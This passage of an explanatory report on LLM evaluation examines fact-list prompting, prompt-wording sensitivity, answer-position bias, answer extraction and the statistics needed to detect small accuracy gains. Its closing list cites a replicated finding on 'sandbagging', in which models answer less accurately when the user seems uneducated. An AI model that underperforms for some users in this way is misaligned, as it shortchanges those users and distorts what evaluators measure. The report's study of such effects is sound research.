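| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.57% | 76.52% | 6,370 | 6,290 |

The first three models scored 4 to 6 points higher with built-in reasoning than with the written request alone, and used about four to five times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about the same number of tokens in both modes, so it evidently reasoned at length even with its reasoning mode off.

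### Whether reasoning models recall all they can

Meincke and colleagues' results might suggest that reasoning models already do their best without any prompting. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this for recall in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They asked four reasoning models questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, which comes from real Google searches, without giving them documents or answer options. They compared a plain instruction to answer with the same instruction plus the words "think step-by-step", and used the mathematics benchmark MATH as a contrast.

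| Model | TriviaQA, plain | TriviaQA, cue | Natural Questions, plain | Natural Questions, cue | MATH, plain | MATH, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% | 56.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% | 61.2% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 91.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

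The step-by-step cue raised recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Built-in reasoning made a much bigger difference, since recall fell by 6.9 points on average when Ma and Hewitt forced the three open models to leave their reasoning empty.

They conclude that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning on recall by default, probably because their training rewards success in mathematics and code. The results for the three smaller models fit this explanation, since the cue lowered their MATH scores. GPT-5.2 fits it less well, because the cue raised its MATH score by 1.2 points, slightly more than it raised its recall. For the strongest model, the benefit may therefore not be specific to knowledge.

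Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, much larger gains than the cue had produced. The gain on a benchmark outside the training data suggests that the model had room to use its knowledge better, though it may also have learned to guess better.

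The improvement is hard to see in the reasoning. When asked who wrote the stories in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an invented "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model directly named Rudyard Kipling. In many such cases, the trained model named the right answer earlier rather than reasoning more deeply.

The cue's benefit also depends on how the tester marks the answers. For the scores above, a separate model picked out one answer from each reply, and that answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. On this measure, adding the cue to the trained model raised its Natural Questions score by a further 1.6 points. When the whole answer had to match an accepted answer exactly, the cue lowered the score by 3.1 points.

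These results are compatible with those of Meincke and colleagues, who found changes of about 3 points in either direction for reasoning models. Those changes are larger than Ma and Hewitt's average of 0.8, but the two teams' measurements differed in precision. On 198 questions, 0.8 points is fewer than two extra correct answers, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of a typical GPQA Diamond score at about 2.6 points. Asking each question 25 times reduces the variation between runs but doesn't add new questions. A cue could help recall slightly and consistently without showing up in a test of this size.

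The tasks also differ. GPQA questions often require the kind of scientific derivation that reasoning models are trained to do, while trivia questions mostly require recalling one stored fact. A cue that makes a model spend longer on recall can therefore help more with trivia. Still, a gain of less than a point has little practical use for most people, even if it is real.

### What a fact list could still add

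A reasoning model asked to list facts will often write down things it would have recalled anyway. Gekhman and colleagues found that such models' reasoning on simple questions already consists largely of related facts and possible answers. The list can help only if it includes something the default reasoning misses or keeps the model from pursuing a mistaken line of reasoning.

There may be room for this, because default reasoning on factual questions can be very short. Before Ma and Hewitt trained it, GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 94 tokens on TriviaQA and 43 on StrategyQA. But on TriviaQA it already wrote more before wrong answers (174 tokens on average) than before right ones (41), so a prompt that only makes the reasoning longer may not supply the missing fact.

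The closest test so far, *ReasonLab*, gives little reason to expect a gain from self-generated fact lists, since even a background document barely changed accuracy on models that reason by default. Ma and Hewitt's results also suggest a small gain at best, though they used a general cue rather than a specific prompt for facts.

A fact list can help more when a tester turns reasoning off, for example to save time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only with thinking. Having a model list facts before it answers might recover some of these, but the model would have to produce the useful facts without the reasoning that normally helps it recall them.

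### Scores near the ceiling

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4% on GPQA Diamond in a test that Epoch AI ran in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Epoch AI calls the benchmark "clearly saturated", and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy test.

A second prompt can raise accuracy by at most the share of questions the model got wrong under the first. At 96.4% accuracy, that is 3.6 points, or about seven questions. Suppose a fact list corrects a third of a model's mistakes and causes no new ones. A model that starts at 60% would gain 13.3 points, while one that starts at 96.4% would gain 1.2 points, or about two questions. A single run at 96.4% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a tester could easily miss the smaller gain.

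Comparing the share of mistakes that a prompt removes can make results at different levels easier to interpret:

share removed = (A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

With Ma and Hewitt's cue, GPT-5.2 gained 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.1 on Natural Questions. The smaller gain on TriviaQA removed 7.6% of the mistakes, compared with 2.6% on Natural Questions. The percentage of mistakes removed becomes unstable when accuracy is very close to 100%, because one question can be a large share of the remaining mistakes.

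The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, because some questions have faulty answer keys. *chain-of-thought in large language models*, a blog post by bythyag, reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o initially scored about 86% on CommonsenseQA, and that some questions were vague or had options that meant the same thing. When GPT-5 re-marked the answers, accuracy rose to about 93%. If GPT-5 judged correctly, about half the apparent mistakes were acceptable answers, and no prompt should be expected to change them. But GPT-5 may have been too lenient, and the post is a weaker source than the papers above. After the re-marking, examples with reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score only from 93.16% to 93.77%.

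Two prompts can also produce nearly the same score because the model reasons under both. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, bythyag found that GPT-4.1 scored 94.81% after examples that showed only answers and 94.88% after examples that showed the reasoning. Its score fell to 48.8% when it had to give the answer before the explanation. Comparing only the first two prompts would not show how much GPT-4.1's accuracy depends on reasoning before it answers.

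Harder tests still show clear differences among recent models and among ways of running them. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on questions with an unstated physical constraint, at 73%. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had the lowest score, at 47%, and the much older GPT-4o mini had the highest, at 73%.

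GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 90% on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard, so a better prompt could have added less than 10 points to either. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) asks models to sort astronomical observations into five classes. On this task, turning on extended reasoning raised the accuracy of these two models and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points, but the smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-4B, did markedly worse with reasoning on.

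## Wording, answer format and the reading of answers

Adding a list of facts also makes a prompt longer, moves the question and options, and can change how the model phrases its answer. Any of these can affect accuracy without adding knowledge, so a tester who measures a gain from facts should know how large these other effects are.

### Wording and layout

In their 100-run tests on GPQA Diamond, Meincke and colleagues also tried small changes of wording with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their standard prompt included an instruction to write the choice after the words "The correct answer is". Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points, from about 30% to about 21%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell by 12.1 points.

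These drops are in consistency, not ordinary accuracy. When a question needed only a majority of right answers to pass, GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower without the instruction and GPT-4o mini scored 1.5 points higher, and neither difference was significant. When all 100 replies must be right, a question also fails if the scoring program misreads one of them, which is more likely when the model isn't given a set phrase to use.

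The researchers also compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" with ones that began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall results did not differ significantly between the two. Its share of right answers on individual questions differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other, but these differences cancelled out in the total. These two gaps are the extremes among 198 questions, but they are still far too large to be chance over 100 attempts. If a model gets a single question right only after listing facts, that is therefore weak evidence that the facts helped, since replacing an order with a request can have the same effect.

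Older models were more sensitive, even to layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) explains that Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this changed the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points when the prompt included solved examples. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points and the median was 6.4, across 320 formats and 53 tasks. The median is a better guide to what a tester would usually see. Even so, the spread between the best and worst of many formats is larger than the typical gap between two of them, so it isn't directly comparable with the gain from one new prompt.

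Newer models still show some of this sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the leading models reacted to changes in the prompt much as smaller ones did. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%, but unlike a change of spacing, a typing error can also make a question harder to understand.

### The order and letters of the options

A model may favour an option because of its letter or place in the list, regardless of its content. Researchers call this *selection bias*. According to Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Zheng and colleagues documented that models chose some positions, such as option A, disproportionately often.

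Average accuracy can hide this bias completely. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and picks D for the rest. If D is always right on the rest, the model scores 100% overall, and if D is never right, it scores 60%. If each of the four letters is right equally often, it scores 70%, the same as it would average by guessing at random on those questions. A prompt that switched its default letter to A would then change which questions it got right but not how many.

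The distribution of chosen letters can reveal a preference for one letter or position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from scientific papers scored an unremarkable 84% on 50 questions, but it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was also the last option, so a single ordering could not show whether the system preferred the letter or the final position. The researchers then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain that came from two changed answers.

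Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave models about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A the first time, then always at B, then C, then D. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, with built-in reasoning off.

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
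|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step prompts reduce the bias. The evidence for step-by-step prompts is good for most models, though GPT-5.2 did not benefit. Size is a less reliable guide, since Qwen3-235B was more biased than Qwen3-8B with both direct prompts. Solved examples can also create a preference. With five of them, the smallest model lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues note that the right answers in such examples may be spread unevenly across the letters.

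The bias can also be much stronger in languages other than English. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

A model's preference for certain answer letters may cause it to miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly. If so, having the model write something before it answers may raise accuracy by weakening that preference. The same gain could appear whether the model writes facts or reasoning.

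### What the options give away

The options alone can help a model find the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always picking the most common letter would. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. People wrote the right endings on that benchmark and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

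To test whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, the researchers restored the question and replaced all four options with the text of the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do better than guessing. Scores stayed close to the baseline, so this kind of memorisation explains little of the result.

In another test, the models judged each option on its own as true or false. If a model called m options true and the right one was among them, it scored 1/m, the chance of picking the right one at random from that group. It scored 0 if it called only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, which suggests that the models were comparing the options when they saw them together.

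Newer models can also score well above chance when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found this for all 12 models they tested on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the question. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the question and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the options.

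Some of the reasoning used shallow clues. In one question, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

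Models also drew on real knowledge in their reasoning, and often tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, when they answered correctly, the question they inferred matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test.

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about the same with and without seeing the question when they answered directly. The difference was clearly larger when they used reasoning. A list of facts about the options could help a model rule some of them out, even if none of the facts is relevant to the question.

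### Reading the answer

Molfese and colleagues compared ways of extracting answers from the replies of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One method searches the reply for set patterns, and another uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection from MMLU. The first two columns of figures give average accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the share of replies in which the pattern search found no answer.

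| Prompt | Pattern search | xFinder | No pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 57.8 | 59.7 | 5.5% |
| Step by step | 57.6 | 60.3 | 8.2% |
| Set answer format | 57.7 | 58.0 | 0.6% |
| Solved examples | 60.3 | 60.7 | 0.8% |

The step-by-step prompt scored 0.1 points lower than the prompt with a set answer format when pattern search extracted the answers, and 2.3 points higher when xFinder did. The replies were the same, so a tester could find either no effect or a modest benefit from step-by-step prompting, depending only on the extraction method. PREP's gains over the direct prompt on the public question sets were of similar size.

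Four people also read a sample of 1,000 replies. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 when two readers always agree. Pattern search scored 97.9 against the human readers when the prompt set an answer format but 84.3 with the step-by-step prompt. The larger version of xFinder fell from 98.4 to 89.7. Agreement among the human readers fell only from 98.7 to 97.0, so the longer replies were usually clear to a human reader.

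In most of their disagreements, xFinder named an option and the human readers found no valid answer. In one reply, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The researchers created 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid.

xFinder can also answer the question itself. When Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that didn't settle on any option, the larger version still named one for up to 67.6% of ARC questions, and 82.3% of those were right. An extraction model can thus add its own knowledge to another model's score.

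### When the tester asks only for a letter

Asking for only a letter avoids most extraction errors, but it also stops the model from working through the question. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that this reversed a comparison between models. They trained several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals on 300 commonsense questions. The trained models scored 3.0 points lower, and the deficit appeared in all 12 trained versions. When the researchers asked the same questions again but requested only a letter, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals. The researchers withdrew their claim that the training had damaged the models' common sense.

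On 300 questions, 3.0 points is nine answers and 1.7 points is five. Twelve results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they appear, because any luck in an original model's score affects the results for all the versions trained from it. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the deficit depended on the format, but weak evidence that the trained models had better common sense.

The bare-letter prompt can also distort scores. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Those questions probably require intermediate steps that the model could not write out.

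A mistake in the scoring program caused a much larger error. The prompt called for a final line stating the answer, but the program took the last option mentioned in the reply. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong, the program recorded one of the wrong ones. In one comparison, this gave a trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the program checked the requested line first.

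A model that fails to write that line can also appear to have lost ability. On Greek mathematics questions, one trained Qwen model scored 83.3%, while the original model scored 92.9%. Among replies that included the line, they scored 95.8% and 96.0%. The missing lines probably explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because leaving out the other replies may also leave out harder questions.

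### Working on the question before seeing the options

Testers can withhold the answer options to reduce the help they give a model. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared several question formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason about the options than when they answered in their own words.

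Guessing accounts for some of that. If a model answers a share F of questions correctly in its own words and guesses among k options on the rest, its expected score is

F × (k − 1)/k + 1/k

A model that scores 60% without options would be expected to score 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the questions it can't answer. Nearly every model in the study scored higher than this. Strict marking may explain some of the remaining difference, since a program checked the free answers and could reject a correct one in an unexpected form. Choosing the option closest to its own wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

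*Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) splits the task into two calls. In the first, the model sees the question without the options and writes a full response. In the second, a reader, which can be the same model or a different one, sees that response and the options, but not the question, and picks the option that fits best. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond in per cent.

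| Model | Standard | Two stages, same model reads | Two stages, GPT-4o reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 30.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 32.3 | 30.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.4 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 58.1 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

The difference in score between the best and worst models falls from 37.4 points to 21.2 when each model reads its own response, and to about 12 when GPT-4o reads the responses. Yan and colleagues conclude that the standard format exaggerates differences in ability. Some of the narrowing has a simpler cause. Llama scores below chance in the standard format, and the program could not read many of its replies. Without Llama, the difference still falls, from 27.8 points to 21.2 and then to about 12.

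The choice of reader also matters. Every reader picked the right option at least 95% of the time when given explanations written by human experts. The readers therefore seldom misread a good answer, but this test does not show how they handle a vague or mistaken one. GPT-4o may sometimes have chosen an option by its own judgment, as xFinder did. That would bring the models' scores closer together.

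This scaffold resembles PREP, except that PREP's second call includes the question. Llama gained 11.1 points from splitting the work between two calls, with no other source of knowledge. When it instead answered the standard question twice, with its first response in view the second time, its score fell by 2.5 points, so the extra call alone did not cause the gain. Part of PREP's advantage could likewise come from separating work on the question from formatting the answer.

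### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have reported. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks. On the multiple-choice sets, some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked the model to answer in a set sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by its choice.

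In one study, researchers first scored open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. On ARC, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the researchers instead had the models write their answers and used another model to judge whether each reply matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A model that follows a template asking for "I have chosen option C" should begin with "I", so the probability it gives to "C" as its first word may be a poor measure of its choice.

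The same change reduced the variation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so scoring may also explain some of the extreme results from that period. Rule-based scoring is not inherently unstable, since it was about as stable as the judge on MATH, where a careful program recognises equivalent expressions.

However, the comparison changes both elicitation and scoring, because the models wrote out their replies only when the judge scored them. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models answer in their own way.

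Hua and colleagues also report that the ranking of models was more consistent across templates, as measured by a correlation that equals 1 when the order never changes. For the same four open models, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Their higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond includes three stronger commercial models, which are easier to rank above the others.

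Their argument fits the evidence on averages well. Meincke and colleagues found almost no difference in majority accuracy between prompts, and Molfese and colleagues could create or remove a small gain by changing how they read the replies. The argument is less convincing for individual questions. Even when people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, 48% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others.

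Scoring errors also can't easily explain selection bias. A program that fails to read some replies should do so about equally often wherever the right answer is, but DeepSeek-V4's accuracy with a direct prompt varied by 8.1 points depending on that position. Phi-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 6.6 points when it worked without the options and then read its own response, even though the program could read all its final answers.

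## Designing an experiment that can detect a shift

A 2-point rise in accuracy after adding a fact list could have causes other than the facts. The extra text may have helped regardless of its content, the scoring program may have read more of the new replies correctly, or the rise may be chance. To rule these out, a tester needs control conditions, checks on how the program read the replies, and enough questions.

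### Six conditions

In a full test, the same model answers the same questions under six conditions, and only the text before the question changes.

| Condition | Text before the question | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | – |
| Filler | Meaningless text as long as the fact list | Direct | Extra tokens and a later position for the question |
| Irrelevant facts | True statements about another subject | Filler | Meaningful text that has no bearing on the question |
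| Own facts | A list from the answering model | Irrelevant facts | Relevance of the content |
| Another model's facts | A list from a different model, usually a stronger one | Own facts | Knowledge or list-writing skill that the answering model lacks |
| Reference facts | Statements from a textbook or the benchmark's writers | Own facts | What the model's own list leaves out or gets wrong |

Suppose a model scores 70% with the direct prompt, 71% with filler, 70% with irrelevant facts, 74% with its own facts and 86% with reference facts. The relevance of its own facts then adds about 4 points, and extra length adds little. The 12-point gap between its own facts and the reference facts suggests that it can use better facts than it writes. Only the own-facts condition measures what the model can do unaided, because lists from another model or a textbook add outside information.

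Testers can easily get irrelevant facts by swapping lists between questions, so that a question about eggs comes with facts about magnets. The swapped lists match the originals in style and average length, but the tester should remove false statements from them. It also helps to test a corrected version of the model's own lists, because mistakes in a relevant list can lower accuracy even as its relevant facts raise it.

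The rest of the prompt has to stay the same across conditions, since small differences in layout can outweigh the effect of the facts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 54.9% of the time when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words", 48.2% with a longer version and 36.7% when the number came at the end of the sentence. PREP's message introduces its list as facts relevant to the question, which would be untrue of filler, so a neutral heading such as "Text:" would suit every condition.

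### Checks on the lists and the replies

A fact list can contain the answer. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can give a separate model the list and the options but not the question, and have it choose an answer. The fair baseline is that model's score with the options alone, which can be well above chance.

If many lists state an answer to the question, the tester can drop those questions from every condition and compare the accuracies again. The tester should drop them whether the stated answer is right or wrong. Dropping only the questions whose lists state the right answer would keep the misleading lists and make fact lists look worse than they are.

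The tester needs to count unanswered questions separately for each condition. The tester can then score them once as wrong and once as random guesses to see whether the result holds both ways. Yu and colleagues report that their models left about 2% of questions unanswered overall, more than PREP's entire 0.73-point gain over the direct prompt on CommonsenseQA.

To find extraction errors, people can read replies from each condition without knowing which prompt produced them. They should first read a random sample to estimate the error rate, then the replies on which two extraction methods disagree.

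### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The tester wants the model's average score on that larger set. If the accuracy on n questions is p, its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Phi-3 scored 67% with the direct prompt on the 100 shared-material questions, so the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 100), or 4.7 points, and the interval runs from about 58% to 76%. If Phi-3 scored about the same with a second prompt on 100 different questions, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 6.6 points.

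### Comparing two prompts question by question

Two prompts usually get the same questions, and a question that is hard under one tends to be hard under the other. A *paired comparison* uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose a model answers 500 questions twice, with these results:

| | Right with direct prompt | Wrong with direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with fact list | 340 | 62 |
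| Wrong with fact list | 38 | 60 |

Accuracy is 75.6% with the direct prompt and 80.4% with the fact list. The 4.8-point gap comes entirely from the 100 questions on which exactly one prompt was right. If d is the share of such questions, here 0.20, the standard error of the gap is approximately

SE ≈ √(d / n)

which is 2.0 points. (The exact formula subtracts the square of the gap from d, which makes little difference when the gap is small.) Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 2.6 points. The gap is 2.4 standard errors in the paired comparison and 1.8 in the unpaired one, so only the paired comparison passes the usual 5% threshold for significance.

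*McNemar's test* applies the same idea to the counts. If the two prompts were equally good, each of those 100 questions would be as likely to favour one prompt as the other, like a coin toss. With b questions right only with the fact list and c right only with the direct prompt, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (62 − 38)² / 100 = 5.76

Chance alone produces a value this large about 2% of the time. If only a couple of dozen questions changed, the tester should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

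### How many questions a test needs

A test can miss a real gap if it has too few questions. *Power* is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions, which for one answer per prompt simplifies to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where δ is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions.

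| Share of questions on which one prompt is right (d) | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7,800 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 0.20 | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 0.30 | 23,500 | 5,900 | 1,470 |

A value of 0.20 is plausible for a fact list. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-3 8B's marks differed between two equivalent wordings of a question 17.2% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding facts changes the prompt more than rewording does. In the sample that Bian and colleagues chose, 24% of ChatGPT's answers changed between right and wrong when it was given its own descriptions.

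Most experiments on fact lists are too small to detect the gains they report. At d = 0.20, an experiment with 500 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.6 points. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the gap would have to be about 9 points to have the same chance of being detected.

### What the PREP results can support

On CommonsenseQA, three models answered the same 500 questions, giving 1,500 answers for each prompt. If the answers were independent, the gap between two prompts would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. PREP's lead of 0.73 points over the direct prompt is about half a standard error, well within noise. Its 4.47-point lead over the step-by-step prompt is about 2.8 standard errors, a gap that would arise by chance in roughly one in 200 tests.

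But the answers are not independent. All three models answered every question, and PREP may work well on the same questions for each model, so the 1,500 answers carry less information than answers to 1,500 separate questions would. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors for related items. In Miller's paper, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a benchmark of 2,500 items made from 250 mathematics questions in several languages.

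Pairing instead lowers the standard error, because both prompts got the same questions. Calculating it exactly requires the results for each question, which the PREP paper does not report. If d was 0.20, the standard error would be 1.2 points if the three models' gains fell on unrelated questions and 2.0 points if they fell on the same ones. The 4.47-point lead would then be between 2.2 and 3.9 standard errors, so it is probably real for these three models on questions of this kind.

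The lead is much less certain to hold for other models. PREP scored 0.8 points below the step-by-step prompt with Phi-3, 10.2 above it with Aya 23 and 4.0 above it with Command-R. If we treat the three models as a sample, the average lead has a standard error of 3.2 points and is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. Zhan and colleagues account for the choice of models by repeatedly resampling companies, then models within each company, then tasks.

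The evidence that PREP beats the direct prompt looks stronger when the three public question sets are pooled. PREP produced 90 more correct answers out of 4,500, a gain of 2.0 points, and each of the three models improved on average. With d again at 0.20, the gain is between 1.7 and 3.0 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Asking more than once

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds random error to its score. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this error, but not the error from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of the original variance.

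Miller calculates that, when comparing two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. The 13.2 figure is higher than the 9 points above because Miller's example assumes more randomness in the answers.

A tester should average the repeated answers to each question before the analysis. Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results will understate the error.

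With fact lists, both the list and the answer vary randomly, so the tester should have the model write a new list for each repeat. Ten answers based on one list would measure the effect of that list, which might be unusually good or bad.

Setting the temperature to 0, as Yu and colleagues did, does not replace repeats. Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because it can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of being right varies evenly from one third to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its accuracy is 67% when it samples its answers, but 75% at temperature 0, where it always gives the more likely answer. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold.

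Even when Faghih and colleagues had models always pick the most likely token, an answer's mark changed between repeats of the same prompt in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Choosing a prompt and counting the comparisons

Testers often try several versions of a prompt before they settle on one. If they use the test questions to choose the best version, part of its score is luck. Suppose 11 fact-list prompts are equally good and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 2 points. The prompt with the largest measured gain will appear, on average, 3.2 points better than it is.

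A researcher can fit a prompt to the test questions without intending to cheat. Silver's *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* describes how this can happen gradually, through small changes over a long project. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. Yu and colleagues developed PREP on the shared-material questions, so the 9-point gain on those questions is weaker evidence.

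Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If there are no real differences, 20 independent comparisons will produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. PREP had six rivals on four question sets, which makes 24 comparisons of average accuracy. With this correction, a lead would have to reach about 3.1 standard errors to be significant, and the 2.8 calculated above for CommonsenseQA would fall short.

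A tester can avoid most of this penalty by naming one main comparison before collecting any answers, which also makes the experiment a test of a definite claim. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes *prompt engineering*, which looks for the best prompt for a particular model and task, from *prompt science*, which tests falsifiable claims about how models behave.

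For a fact list, comparing the model's own facts with irrelevant facts is a good choice because it isolates relevance. If the tester wants equal confidence in all five comparisons in the table of conditions, each needs a 1% significance threshold. Detecting a 2-point gap at d = 0.20 then takes about 5,800 questions instead of 3,900.

### A replication of well-known prompts

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, tried to repeat six published findings:

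- *Chain of thought*: asking for step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy.
- *EmotionPrompting*: emotional lines such as "This is very important to my career" improve it.
- *ExpertPrompting*: giving the model the role of an expert improves it.
- *Re-Reading*: repeating the question improves it.
- *Rephrase-and-Respond*: having the model reword the question before answering improves it.
- *Sandbagging*: models answer less accurately when the user seems uneducated.

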